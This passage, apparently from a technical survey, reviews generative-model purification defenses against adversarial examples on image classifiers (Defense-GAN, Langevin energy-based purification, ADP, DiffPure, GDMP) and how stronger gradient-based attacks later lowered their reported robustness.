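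Accuracy fell to 3% with Athalye and colleagues' settings, which allow 20,000 search steps. The search varies more from run to run with the original 200 steps, so Jalal and colleagues tried several larger values of σ for each image, and accuracy fell to 5%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also describes Defense-GAN as broken by this work.

The budget of 0.0051 was generous. It is a Euclidean length of 4 divided by the 784 pixels, and a change of length 4 is enough to turn 16 pixels from black to white. An attacker needed an average length of only 1.45 to fool the undefended classifier. Defense-GAN might keep more accuracy at a smaller budget, but the original paper claimed robustness to FGSM changes of 0.3 per pixel, which can have a length of up to 8.4.

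### Do adversarial examples leave the manifold?

The hypothesis that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold is hard to test on real images because their manifold is unknown. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset of letters from 1,000 fonts, each shifted, rotated, scaled or slanted by known amounts, so that they could find the closest valid letter to any adversarial example. It was almost always the original image, which means the perturbation had moved the image in a direction nearly perpendicular to the manifold. Results were similar on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbors.

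This supports the first half of the hypothesis, at least for ordinary attacks. But an ordinary attack leaves the manifold because that is the easiest way to fool the classifier, and an attacker can choose not to. Stutz and colleagues also searched along the manifold, by changing an image's latent code instead of its pixels:

maximize over ζ: L( f(dec(z + ζ)), y ) subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3

The decoder dec turns a latent code into an image. Each class in the real datasets had its own decoder, trained separately so that the changed image would still belong to the right class. This method also found adversarial examples, though with more difficulty and usually with larger changes to the pixels. These examples didn't look like noise. In one, a handwritten 8 had lost its tail.

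A toy example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose each image has two coordinates, h and v. Natural images always have v = 0, and an image shows a cat whenever h is above 0. An imperfect classifier outputs "cat" when h + 10v is above 0.2, so it classifies the cat image (0.3, 0) correctly. Lowering v by slightly more than 0.01 changes the output, because training on natural images never penalized the classifier for using v. A projector that resets v to 0 undoes this attack. But lowering h by slightly more than 0.1 also changes the output, and the projector does not undo this change because the result is still a natural image of a cat. With the projector, the attack still works but needs a change about ten times as large.

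The remaining error lies in the classifier, which draws its boundary in the wrong place among natural images. Stutz and colleagues describe on-manifold adversarial examples as generalization errors, like a classifier's mistakes on ordinary test images. A classifier with 95% clean accuracy makes such mistakes on one test image in 20, and an attacker can search for them near the other 19. Such errors can occur even in a simple problem like the one in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), where the data lie on two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3 and the manifold is known exactly. Stutz and colleagues cite the paper as earlier evidence that adversarial examples can lie on the manifold.

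Attackers have since adopted projection too. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) describes an attack that moves its images toward the data manifold as it runs, while staying within the perturbation budget. This is meant to remove changes that fool only the attacker's substitute model, so that the adversarial examples transfer better to unknown models.

### The cost of redrawing a photograph

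Projection can also lower accuracy when there is no attack, if the generative model can't reproduce the input. On MNIST the loss is small. The classifier in *Stochastic Substitute Training* scored 99.26% on the test images and 97.13% on the generator's outputs. Photographs are much harder for this kind of GAN, and Samangouei and colleagues gave no results for CIFAR-10. *Defense-VAE* (2018), which proposes a rival method, reports a test of their code on that dataset. One network's accuracy fell from 61.76% without an attack to 10.39% on transferred FGSM examples. Defense-GAN raised it only to 11.68%, while random guessing would give 10%.

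*Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) found that Defense-GAN's reconstructions did not preserve the features needed for classification. Their mean squared error on CIFAR-10 was about 0.01, roughly ten times that of the method it was compared with. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is a typical error of about 25/255 per value, three times the usual attack budget. Reconstruction this inaccurate can easily do more damage than the perturbation it is supposed to remove.

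MagNet and PixelDefend lose much less clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, four and seven percentage points, because their outputs stay closer to the input. But this also lets more of the attacker's changes through. A model flexible enough to reproduce every photograph may reproduce the perturbation as well, as Defense-GAN began to do on MNIST after 400 steps. (Diffusion models, which came later, reproduce photographs far better than these early GANs.)

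### Training on the generator's output

Samangouei and colleagues acknowledged that their defense depended on the quality of the GAN. A better GAN would help with clean accuracy, but not with adversarial examples that lie within its range. The classifier has to improve to handle those. Jalal and colleagues tried to improve it by adding the overpowered attack to adversarial training.

They started with an MNIST network adversarially trained with PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. They then used the overpowered attack to generate 50 pairs of similar images that the network classified differently. They took one training step to bring the predictions for each pair closer together, ran five more rounds of ordinary adversarial training, and repeated the whole cycle about ten times. The table shows accuracy on MNIST test images under 40 steps of PGD. TRADES is another form of adversarial training.

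| ℓ2 budget | Adversarial training with PGD | TRADES | With the overpowered attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| 2.5 | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |

Jalal and colleagues think the extra pairs help because ordinary adversarial training perturbs only the training images. Under attack, their network reached 100% accuracy on those images but stalled at about 90% on test images. The generator can supply images the network has never seen.

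The second row of the table is suspicious and may reflect gradient masking. When the budget rose from 1.5 to 2.5, the other two networks lost 14 and 22 points, but this one lost only one point, even though it had also trained at 1.5. Running PGD for 100 steps made almost no difference, but an attack without gradients, or one using a different loss, would have been a better check.

On CelebA, the overpowered attack found pairs of nearly identical faces, often differing in details such as facial hair or the width of the eyes. Before the extra training, the gender classifier gave the two faces different labels in 57% of the pairs that were close enough to count. The training reduced this to 22%, which is still high for a classifier trained against this attack, and made the classifier less confident about borderline faces.

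The method also depends on how good the generative model is. If the model's images are far from real ones, the classifier learns to resist attacks on the wrong images. Jalal and colleagues found that training on too many generated pairs could make the classifier overfit to the generator's artifacts and guess at random, even on MNIST.

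## Langevin purification with energy-based and score-based models

PixelDefend makes an image more probable by adjusting one color value at a time, whereas Langevin purification changes all the values together in small steps and adds fresh random noise at each step. This long random walk is meant to remove the perturbation but keep the image's class. Each step requires the direction in which the current image's probability rises fastest, which both energy-based and score-based models can provide.

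### A random walk downhill

An energy-based model is a network U that assigns each image a single number, its energy. Images with low energy are probable:

p(x) = exp(−U(x)) / Z

Z is the total of exp(−U) over all possible images. Nobody can compute it, but Langevin sampling doesn't need it, because Z is the same for every image and so doesn't affect which direction is downhill. Each step is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (τ²/2) · ∇U(xₖ) + τ · zₖ

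where zₖ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 and τ sets the step size. The gradient term moves the image toward lower energy. The noise keeps it from settling at the nearest low point.

*Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020) sets τ to 0.01 for pixel values from 0 to 1. The noise from one step is therefore smaller than the usual budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), but it builds up. Without the gradient term pulling the image back, the noise would reach a standard deviation of 0.39 after 1,500 steps, about 12 times the budget.

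In theory, a chain that runs forever ends up with the same distribution of images wherever it started. This removes all trace of both the perturbation and the original class, so a frog may turn into a truck. Hill and colleagues therefore relied on the chain's behavior much earlier, when it usually explores one region of low-energy images for a long time before crossing a barrier of higher energy into another. If a region contains only frogs, the chain can scramble the fine detail, including the perturbation, and the image will still show a frog.

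Purifying images with long Langevin runs works only if the images still look realistic at the end. Energy-based models tend to produce realistic images after about 100 steps, but with more steps the images tend to become oversaturated, and a classifier can't label them. Hill and colleagues trained their model with Adam, a fast optimizer, until short runs produced realistic images, then switched to plain gradient descent at a low learning rate until long runs did too.

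### Stochastic Security

The defense runs 1,500 Langevin steps and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. It repeats this 150 times and averages the logits, because single runs can give different labels for the same borderline image. At the speed Hill and colleagues reported, this takes about 20 seconds per image on one graphics card.

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.1%. An oblivious PGD attack at 8/255 reduced it to 78.9%, or to 0.01% when purification used only 10 Langevin steps. The main test was an adaptive attack that combined BPDA, using the identity function, with EOT over 15 runs. With 50 attack steps from each of five random starts, it reduced accuracy to 54.9%. Under this attack, 100 or fewer Langevin steps gave almost no robustness, and the benefit leveled off at around 2,000 steps. For comparison, Hill and colleagues cited 45.8% for standard adversarial training and 62.5%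 for an improved version. Their result was unusual because the classifier was trained only on natural images, not on attacked or purified ones.

Hill and colleagues had several reasons for not backpropagating through the sampler. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, which was not feasible for 1,500 steps. Each step also contains the gradient of U, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives of U. Two earlier energy-based defenses had been tested with gradients through the whole sampler, but a simple oblivious attack was as strong or much stronger. Hill and colleagues suspected that the second derivatives were obscuring the useful gradient. BPDA with EOT was also the strongest attack then known against preprocessors.

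They also used chaos theory to explain the defense's success. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. They measured this growth and found that their sampler was just inside the chaotic range. A small change to the attacked image could therefore produce a very different purified image, which they thought would keep BPDA from getting informative gradients. But that would be gradient masking, much like the exploding gradients that Athalye and colleagues described.

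### Learning to denoise instead

Langevin sampling uses the energy U(x) only through its gradient. In *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) trained a network to output the score, ∇log p(x), directly. For an energy-based model, the score equals −∇U(x).

Their training method, denoising score matching, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a clean image x to get a noisy image x̃, then minimizes

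‖x̃ + σ² · s(x̃) − x‖²

so that the network s learns the correction that leads back to the clean image. Suppose noise with a σ of 0.25 raises a pixel from 0.50 to 0.60. The ideal correction is −0.10, so s should be −0.10 / 0.25², or −1.6. The network can't know the exact noise, so it learns the average correction for images that look like x̃. Yoon and colleagues argued that this suits purification because removing a perturbation is also a kind of denoising. They trained on many noise levels.

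Their defense, Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), first adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 and then takes at most ten steps along the score, without further noise:

x₀ = x + ε, then xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + αₜ₋₁ · s(xₜ₋₁)

The step size α adapts to how much noise seems to remain. ADP repeats the purification ten times and averages the predicted probabilities. The initial noise is about eight times the attacker's budget, so it should mask the perturbation. It also makes the input resemble the noisy images the network trained on.

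ADP had a clean accuracy of 86.1% on CIFAR-10. BPDA with EOT left 70.0% after 40 attack steps and 69.7% after 100, which was better than any of the adversarially trained networks in the comparison. The noise level mattered a great deal:

| Initial noise (σ) | Clean | Oblivious PGD | BPDA with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.4% | 66.9% | 6.1% |
| 0.10 | 93.1% | 87.1% | 41.1% |
| 0.15 | 90.4% | 86.3% | 57.7% |
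| 0.25 | 86.1% | 83.9% | 70.0% |
| 0.40 | 77.4% | 75.8% | 69.7% |

Noise of 0.05 gave very little protection against the adaptive attack, even though it is larger than any change the attacker can make to a single pixel value. This is probably because random changes mostly cancel out, while the attacker's changes add up.

A version without any initial noise kept 76.9% accuracy under BPDA, probably because the attack failed against it. A little noise is unlikely to lower true robustness from 76.9% to 6.1%, although the noise-free version also used different step sizes. Yoon and colleagues also tried SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates the slope by testing random changes to the image. Accuracy fell to 47.6% under SPSA, which suggests gradient masking.

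With the initial noise, accuracy under SPSA was 80.8%, which Yoon and colleagues took as evidence that noise had fixed the weakness. But noise also makes SPSA less reliable, because two queries with the same image can give different answers. Accuracy under the main attack fell from 76.5% with one noise draw per attack step to 70.0% with 15 and 67.6% with 50, which suggests that this attack had not reached full strength either. They listed PGD with the exact gradient through the whole purifier as a possible attack but did not include it in their CIFAR-10 results for adaptive attacks.

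### Direct gradients against ADP

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, pointed out that BPDA was unnecessary because ADP is a series of passes through two differentiable networks, short enough to compute the gradient directly. They ran ten steps of the self-tuning PGD from AutoAttack, with 200 noise draws per step, and accuracy fell to 33.7%. The undefended classifier scored 0%, so ADP helped against this attack, but it made classification 176 times slower.

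Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, got almost the same result with quite different settings. They used 200 PGD steps with 20 draws each. ADP's accuracy was 66.9% under BPDA and 33.5% under direct gradients. The agreement makes it less likely that either evaluation's result depends on a lucky choice of settings. Accuracy was 59.5% under AutoAttack's version for random defenses, so even a standard test would have badly overstated ADP's robustness.

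The identity function approximates ADP poorly because it passes every change in the input to the classifier intact. ADP removes some changes and keeps others, and the exact gradient directs the attack toward the ones it keeps.

ADP can also fail without an attacker causing the failure. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which proposes a different purifier, notes that the score can be zero at improbable images, including some where the network has learned the score incorrectly. ADP moves an image along the score, so the image may stop at one of these points.

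### The first full gradient through 1,500 steps

These evaluations did not settle the question for the long-run energy model, which Lee and Kim still listed at 54.9% under BPDA. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, May 2026) introduced the first attack to use the model's full gradient. Hill had also led the work on the original defense. Ordinary backpropagation for a single CIFAR-10 image ran out of memory somewhere beyond 150 steps, so the attack stored only the intermediate images and noise and recomputed everything else.

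They also had to retrain the model. The derivative of one Langevin step with respect to its input is

I − (τ²/2) · H(x)

where I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of U. The original network used an activation function called Leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.05. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at a corner. A network built from such pieces has no curvature except at the corners, so H is zero almost everywhere. Each step then has the identity as its derivative, and so do 1,500 steps together. The exact gradient is therefore the same as the one from BPDA with the identity function, and computing it gains the attacker nothing.

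The trouble is the same as with rounding. The slope of U does change from place to place, but only in sudden jumps, and a derivative taken between the jumps misses them all. Du and colleagues replaced the activation with a smooth one,

0.51x + 0.49√(x² + 0.01²) − 0.0049

which has nearly the same shape but a rounded corner. The slope now changes gradually, so H contains useful information.

The attack on the retrained model used 100 steps of PGD, with 20 draws per step, on 510 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Each predicted label came from averaging 50 purification runs. The table compares the results with those for the original model.

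| Energy model | Gradient used by the attack | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as first reported | BPDA, fixed step size | 84.1% | 54.9% |
| Original, retested | BPDA, adaptive step size | 81.1% | 53.5% |
| Smooth | BPDA, adaptive step size | 84.5% | 55.1% |
| Smooth | BPDA, fixed step size | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Smooth | Full gradient, fixed step size | 84.5% | 6.08% |

The last two rows use the same model and the same 510 images, so the drop from 49.8% to 6.08% is due to the better gradient. It is far too large to be sampling error. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, accuracy fell from 73.1% with BPDA to 41.8% with the full gradient.

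The 6.08% comes from a retrained model with a smooth activation, and nobody has measured the equivalent figure on the original model, so it is limited evidence about the original defense. But the smooth model doesn't seem to be a weaker substitute. With the same adaptive step size, BPDA left 55.1% on the smooth model and 53.5% on the original, a difference well within sampling error. The two models also have the same structure apart from the activation. Sharp corners in the energy function are unlikely to remove perturbations that rounded ones let through. More likely, they mask the gradient. Du and colleagues leave models with non-smooth activations to future work. One way to test the original is to run it unchanged in the forward pass and use the smooth activation's derivatives in the backward pass, which is BPDA with a much closer approximation than the identity.

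For the smooth model, the result is also evidence that 1,500 steps do not erase an image's perturbation. If they did, a clean image and its attacked copy would lead to the same distribution of purified images, and no gradient could help the attacker. The chain retains enough information about its starting point to preserve the class of most clean images, and the attacker can evidently change that information. The dynamics were also not chaotic enough to make the gradients useless.

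## DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model

ADP adds noise to an image once and then follows a learned score for a few steps. A diffusion model extends this idea to noise levels ranging from faint grain to pure static, and learns to remove the noise gradually. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. DiffPure adds a moderate amount of noise to the incoming image, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The paper reported that DiffPure beat adversarial training under AutoAttack, a test that had mostly not been applied to earlier purifiers.

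### How a diffusion model works

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, describe a process that turns an image into static over 1,000 steps. A single formula gives the image after any number of steps t:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · z

Here x₀ is the original image, with pixel values rescaled to between −1 and 1, and z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Step t replaces a small share βₜ of the image's variance with noise, and βₜ rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. ᾱₜ is the product of the remaining shares, 1 − β, from the first step through step t, and it falls from almost 1 to almost 0.

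To learn the reverse process, a network sees a noisy training image and the step number, and estimates the noise. Training minimizes ‖z − ẑ(xₜ, t)‖², where ẑ is the estimate. Dividing −ẑ by √(1 − ᾱₜ) gives the score of the noisy images, so, as *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) explains, a denoiser and a score network contain the same information. One reverse step is

xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − βₜ / √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ẑ(xₜ, t)) / √(1 − βₜ) + √βₜ · z′

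where z′ is fresh noise, which the final step leaves out. At step 100, the correction changes a typical pixel value by less than 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, while the fresh noise changes it by about 6. The image still gets cleaner overall, because later steps remove most of this noise and add less of their own.

A diffusion model generates a new image by running all 1,000 reverse steps from pure noise. A purifier starts partway through, from a noisy copy of the input image, so much of the original layout remains to guide the denoising. Unlike Defense-GAN, it doesn't have to search for a latent code that reproduces the image.

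### How much noise to add

DiffPure measures time from 0 to 1, so a noise level t* of 0.1 corresponds to 100 of the 1,000 steps. For CIFAR-10 it uses a model from *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), which treats noising and denoising as continuous processes. In practice, DiffPure still computes them in steps of 0.001. The defense has three stages:

1. Mix the input with random noise, using the forward formula at t*.
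2. Run the reverse process from t* back to 0, adding fresh noise along the way.
3. Classify the result.

The noise schedule determines how much of the image is left when denoising begins. CelebA-HQ, in the last row, is a higher-resolution version of CelebA.

| t* | Weight of the image | Weight of the noise | Noise per pixel value, 0–255 scale | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 32 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 attacks |
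| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 41 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ attacks |
| 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 59 | ImageNet |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 122 | CelebA-HQ |

If an attacker raises a pixel value from 120 to 128, a t* of 0.1 shrinks the difference of 8 to 7.6 and adds noise that moves the value by about 41 in a random direction. The outline of a truck survives because it extends over many pixels, and the noise mostly averages out across them. In larger pictures, each feature covers more pixels and can survive more noise. On CelebA-HQ, the noise at a t* of 0.5 outweighs the image by more than three to one, yet a classifier still correctly identified whether the person wore glasses in 93.8% of the purified clean images.

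Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the features that identify the class. On CIFAR-10, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0% but increased accuracy under BPDA with EOT from 77.4% to 81.4%. Nie and colleagues found that clean accuracy kept falling as t* grew, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose and then fell. The best t* depends on the attack used to choose it. Lee and Kim used a stronger attack and only five denoising steps, and found that accuracy under attack peaked at a t* of about 0.2, where the noise is nearly twice as large as at 0.1.

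### Two theorems about the noise

Nie and colleagues supported the design with two theorems. The first compares the distribution of clean images after noising, pₜ, with that of attacked images, qₜ. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two distributions are and is zero only if they are identical:

d/dt KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ) = −½ β(t) · E‖∇log pₜ − ∇log qₜ‖² ≤ 0

The expectation E averages over clean images with noise added. Adding noise shrinks the divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images as long as they differ, so enough noise makes the two distributions nearly indistinguishable.

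But the theorem applies to any two distributions that meet mild smoothness conditions. Noise also makes photographs of cats and dogs harder to tell apart, and the theorem doesn't imply that noise will remove the perturbation before it removes the information that identifies the class. It also doesn't give the size of the gap that remains between the distributions at a t* of 0.1.

For a single image, that gap can be large. Suppose an attacker shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8. After noising at a t* of 0.1, noisy copies of the clean image and of the attacked image form two Gaussian distributions whose centers are about ten standard deviations apart. Someone with both originals could tell which one a noisy copy came from, with less than one error in a million. The noise on each value is five times as large as the perturbation, but, as with ADP, random changes mostly cancel out.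 Whether purification removes the perturbation therefore depends on the denoiser.

The second theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can be from the clean image x. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C_δ + γ · C_s

Here a is the adversarial perturbation and γ is half the integral of β(t) from 0 to t*. C_δ depends on δ and the number of pixel values, and C_s is twice an assumed upper bound on the norm of the score. The last two terms grow with t*, which is a reason not to add too much noise.

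The bound is tightest at a t* of 0, where the purified image is the adversarial example itself, so it can't show that purification removes any of the perturbation. At a t* of 0.1, with δ set to 5% and the same 8/255 perturbation, the first two terms alone allow a typical change of about 71/255 per pixel value. The adversarial example is much closer to the original than that and still gets the wrong label.

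Later work questioned whether the theory explains DiffPure's results. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) noted that experiments had not established how much the shrinking gap contributes to robustness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reported that diffusion models generally push attacked images further from the clean originals. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) pointed out that the theory relies on an accurate score network, but an attacker can choose inputs that make the network inaccurate. A related method can guarantee robustness for individual images, but only against small ℓ2 perturbations, and it requires thousands of noisy copies of each image.

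### The adjoint method and the 512 test images

Nie and colleagues wanted to test DiffPure with gradients through the whole defense, but ordinary backpropagation would have needed too much memory, as with the long-run energy model. They instead used the adjoint method, whose memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps.

The adjoint method starts from the purified image and the gradient of the loss with respect to it. It then solves a second equation from time 0 back up to t*, reconstructing the intermediate images and updating the gradient. Since it recomputes these images instead of storing them, numerical errors can make them differ from the ones in the original run, which makes the gradient wrong.

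The DiffPure paper tested its adjoint method for computing gradients on a one-dimensional Gaussian distribution, where the exact gradient is known, and reported that the error shrank with the step size. For DiffPure itself, reducing the step size from 0.001 to 0.0001 barely changed accuracy under attack. Neither test compares the adjoint gradient with the true gradient of the full network, and attacks with better gradients later lowered DiffPure's accuracy considerably.

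Even with the memory problem solved, the attack was slow. A single PGD step that averages 20 gradients at a t* of 0.1 requires 2,000 denoising steps, plus the gradient computation. Nie and colleagues therefore measured accuracy under attack on 512 randomly chosen images per dataset, which gives an accuracy near 70% a margin of error of about four percentage points. They evaluated most of the competing defenses on the same images, which makes the comparison fairer, but the CIFAR-10 sample seems to have been slightly easier than the full test set. The strongest adversarially trained competitor on the smaller network scored 65.24% on the sample and 63.44% on the full set.

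### What Nie and colleagues reported

They ran AutoAttack's standard version and its version for randomized defenses, and reported the lower result. The table compares DiffPure with the best adversarially trained networks of the same design that used no extra training data.

| Test | Classifier | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02% | 70.64% | 65.24% |
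| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.03% | 78.58% | 78.32% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 67.79% | 40.93% | 37.89% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 71.16% | 44.39% | 39.25% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | DeiT-S | 73.63% | 43.18% | 35.50% |

DiffPure does not train on attacks, so it should not share adversarial training's weakness against unfamiliar ones. Nie and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 with three attacks, including StAdv, which warps the image slightly instead of changing its colors.

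| Defense | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1.0 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against ℓ∞ attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Training against ℓ2 attacks | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Training against StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| Training against visually small changes | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

These results are less impressive because the attacks were not equally strong against both kinds of defense. An attacker can compute the gradient of an adversarially trained network directly, with no randomness, while the attack on DiffPure relied on an approximate gradient and was affected by random draws.

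Nie and colleagues also ran the gradient-free Square Attack, which left accuracy at 85.42% on CIFAR-10, well above the 70.64% under AutoAttack. They took this as evidence against gradient masking. The result shows that AutoAttack's gradients were useful, but they could still have been far from the best available. Square Attack is also less reliable against a randomized defense, for the same reason as SPSA.

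In one experiment, Nie and colleagues kept the diffusion model and t* the same but replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one that, in theory, produces the same distribution of images at each noise level. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 90.79%, but accuracy under AutoAttack dropped to 39.86%. They concluded that randomness makes the defense more robust. Randomness may instead have mostly made the gradients harder to estimate.

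DiffPure also did better than other purifiers under BPDA with EOT. On CIFAR-10, it kept 81.4% accuracy, compared with 70.0% for ADP and 54.9% for the long-run energy model. On CelebA-HQ at 16/255, it kept 90.6% accuracy at detecting glasses and 59.1% at detecting smiles, while the best GAN-based purifier kept 75.0% and 40.4%. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the ones with AutoAttack because BPDA had already overstated ADP's robustness by a wide margin.

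### Steering the denoiser toward the input

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, proposed a similar defense, GDMP, in the same month. They wanted to add more noise without losing the image's content. The attacked image differs only slightly from the clean one, so they used it as a guide during denoising. At each reverse step, GDMP shifts the average of the next image by

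−s · Σ · ∇D(xₜ, x_adv,ₜ)

where x_adv,ₜ is the attacked image with the amount of noise appropriate to step t, D measures the difference between the two images, Σ is the variance of the step, and s sets the strength of the guidance. If D is the squared error, the shift simply pulls each pixel value toward its value in the noisy attacked image.

Guidance can also restore the perturbation. Wang and colleagues therefore made the guidance scale s proportional to the ratio of noise to perturbation, so guidance is strong early in denoising, when the noise is large, and weakens toward the end.

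GDMP can also purify an image several times, adding a little noise each time. In the main CIFAR-10 test, it ran four rounds, each with 36 noising steps and 36 denoising steps. Each round added noise of roughly 16 to each pixel value on the 0-to-255 scale, less than half as much as DiffPure adds at once. The adaptive test used two rounds of 50 steps. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) notes that the ImageNet tests used a single round of 45 steps.

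GDMP's main results were 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 70.94% on ImageNet at 4/255, both under oblivious PGD attacks. Its clean accuracy was 93.5% and 73.71%, respectively. Guidance contributed little even against these attacks, since GDMP without it scored 88.74% on CIFAR-10.

Wang and colleagues also tested GDMP against BPDA. With BPDA and EOT combined, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.57% after 100 attack steps. On ImageNet, accuracy under BPDA was 68.8% at 16/255, four times the usual budget. That is only five points below clean accuracy, which is suspicious because the defense's own noise, about 20 per pixel value, was hardly larger than the perturbation. BPDA was probably a poor attack on GDMP. Lee and Kim later found that guidance made the defense less robust under an attack with better gradients.

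### Running costs

DiffPure's running time grows in proportion to t*. On an NVIDIA V100 graphics card, classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 0.055 seconds without DiffPure and 10.56 seconds with it at a t* of 0.1, about 190 times as long. Classifying one ImageNet image took 0.062 seconds without DiffPure and 17.14 seconds with it at a t* of 0.15. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that this rules out real-time use. They also warned that diffusion models are sensitive to color, so DiffPure can't correct corruptions that change an image's colors.

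Testing takes even more computation. Wang and colleagues needed about five hours on one graphics card to run GDMP on the whole CIFAR-10 test set under the oblivious attack. The adaptive attack took two and a half days on eight faster cards.

Much of this computation is avoidable, at least against weak attacks. Wang and colleagues skipped most of the denoising steps on ImageNet, without guidance. Using a schedule of 25 steps instead of 1,000 made purification 40 times faster. Since GDMP uses only the first 45 of the 1,000 steps on ImageNet, this leaves one or two calls to the denoiser. Accuracy under oblivious PGD was 66.05%, compared with 67.68% for a schedule of 500 steps. Skipping steps also means an attacker needs much less computation to get gradients through the purifier.

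## DiffPure re-attacked with better gradients

Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with gradients from the adjoint method and measured 70.64% accuracy. From 2023 onward, several groups attacked it again with gradients computed in other ways. Most of them measured accuracy between 42% and 48%, which puts DiffPure roughly 20 percentage points behind adversarial training instead of about five ahead.

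### Why the gradient is hard to get

Ordinary backpropagation keeps the output of every layer in memory. At a t* of 0.1, DiffPure calls its denoising network 100 times, and every call passes through tens of layers, so the attacker must store and differentiate a chain of thousands of layers. Lee and Kim could fit only 20 denoising steps on a 40 GB graphics card.

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) pointed to two more obstacles. The gradient may vanish or explode over so many layers, and it varies with the purifier's random noise. Averaging over that noise takes a lot of compute. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) averaged 20 gradients per step over 200 PGD steps, which required 400,000 denoiser calls per image.

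### Four ways to compute it

BPDA with the identity function avoids the problem, but as with ADP, it gives the attacker misleading gradients because it doesn't account for which changes to the input survive purification. Du and colleagues scored one purification of each image and measured 80.39% accuracy under BPDA but 43.53% under the same kind of attack with exact gradients.

The adjoint method reconstructs the earlier images instead of storing them, and its errors can build up. Suppose a step shrinks a number by 10%, from 1 to 0.9. The reverse calculation has only the 0.9 to work from, so it adds back 10% of that and gets 0.99. After 100 steps forward and 100 back, it returns 0.37 instead of 1. DiffPure's steps remove about 2% of the remaining noise at first and over a quarter near the end.

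It is unclear how much of the problem comes from the coarse steps. Nie and colleagues had found that steps one-tenth the size barely changed accuracy under attack, which is hard to explain if coarse steps were the main cause. But Lee and Kim found a similar problem with SODEF, an unrelated defense that passes a classifier's features through a differential equation. With SODEF, they could compare the adjoint method with ordinary backpropagation. AutoAttack left 57.76% accuracy using the former and 49.28% using the latter. The same classifier kept 53.69% without SODEF, so SODEF lowered accuracy under attack, although it had appeared to raise it when tested with the adjoint method.

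Lee and Kim proposed a surrogate for cases where the full purifier doesn't fit in memory. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker backpropagates through a short version of the purifier, with perhaps 10 steps instead of 100, and then submits the resulting image to the real one. The gradient is exact for the short version, which differs slightly from the real defense. The surrogate's main advantage is speed. Du and colleagues needed about 4 minutes per image with it, compared with 18 for gradient checkpointing and 23 for the adjoint method on the same hardware.

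Gradient checkpointing, as in the attack on the long-run energy model, saves only the intermediate images and the noise. For a CIFAR-10 image, the 100 saved images take up only about 1.2 megabytes. On the way back, the attacker loads one saved image xₜ, reruns the single denoising step that follows it, and applies the chain rule:

∂L/∂xₜ = ∂L/∂xₜ₋₁ · ∂xₜ₋₁/∂xₜ

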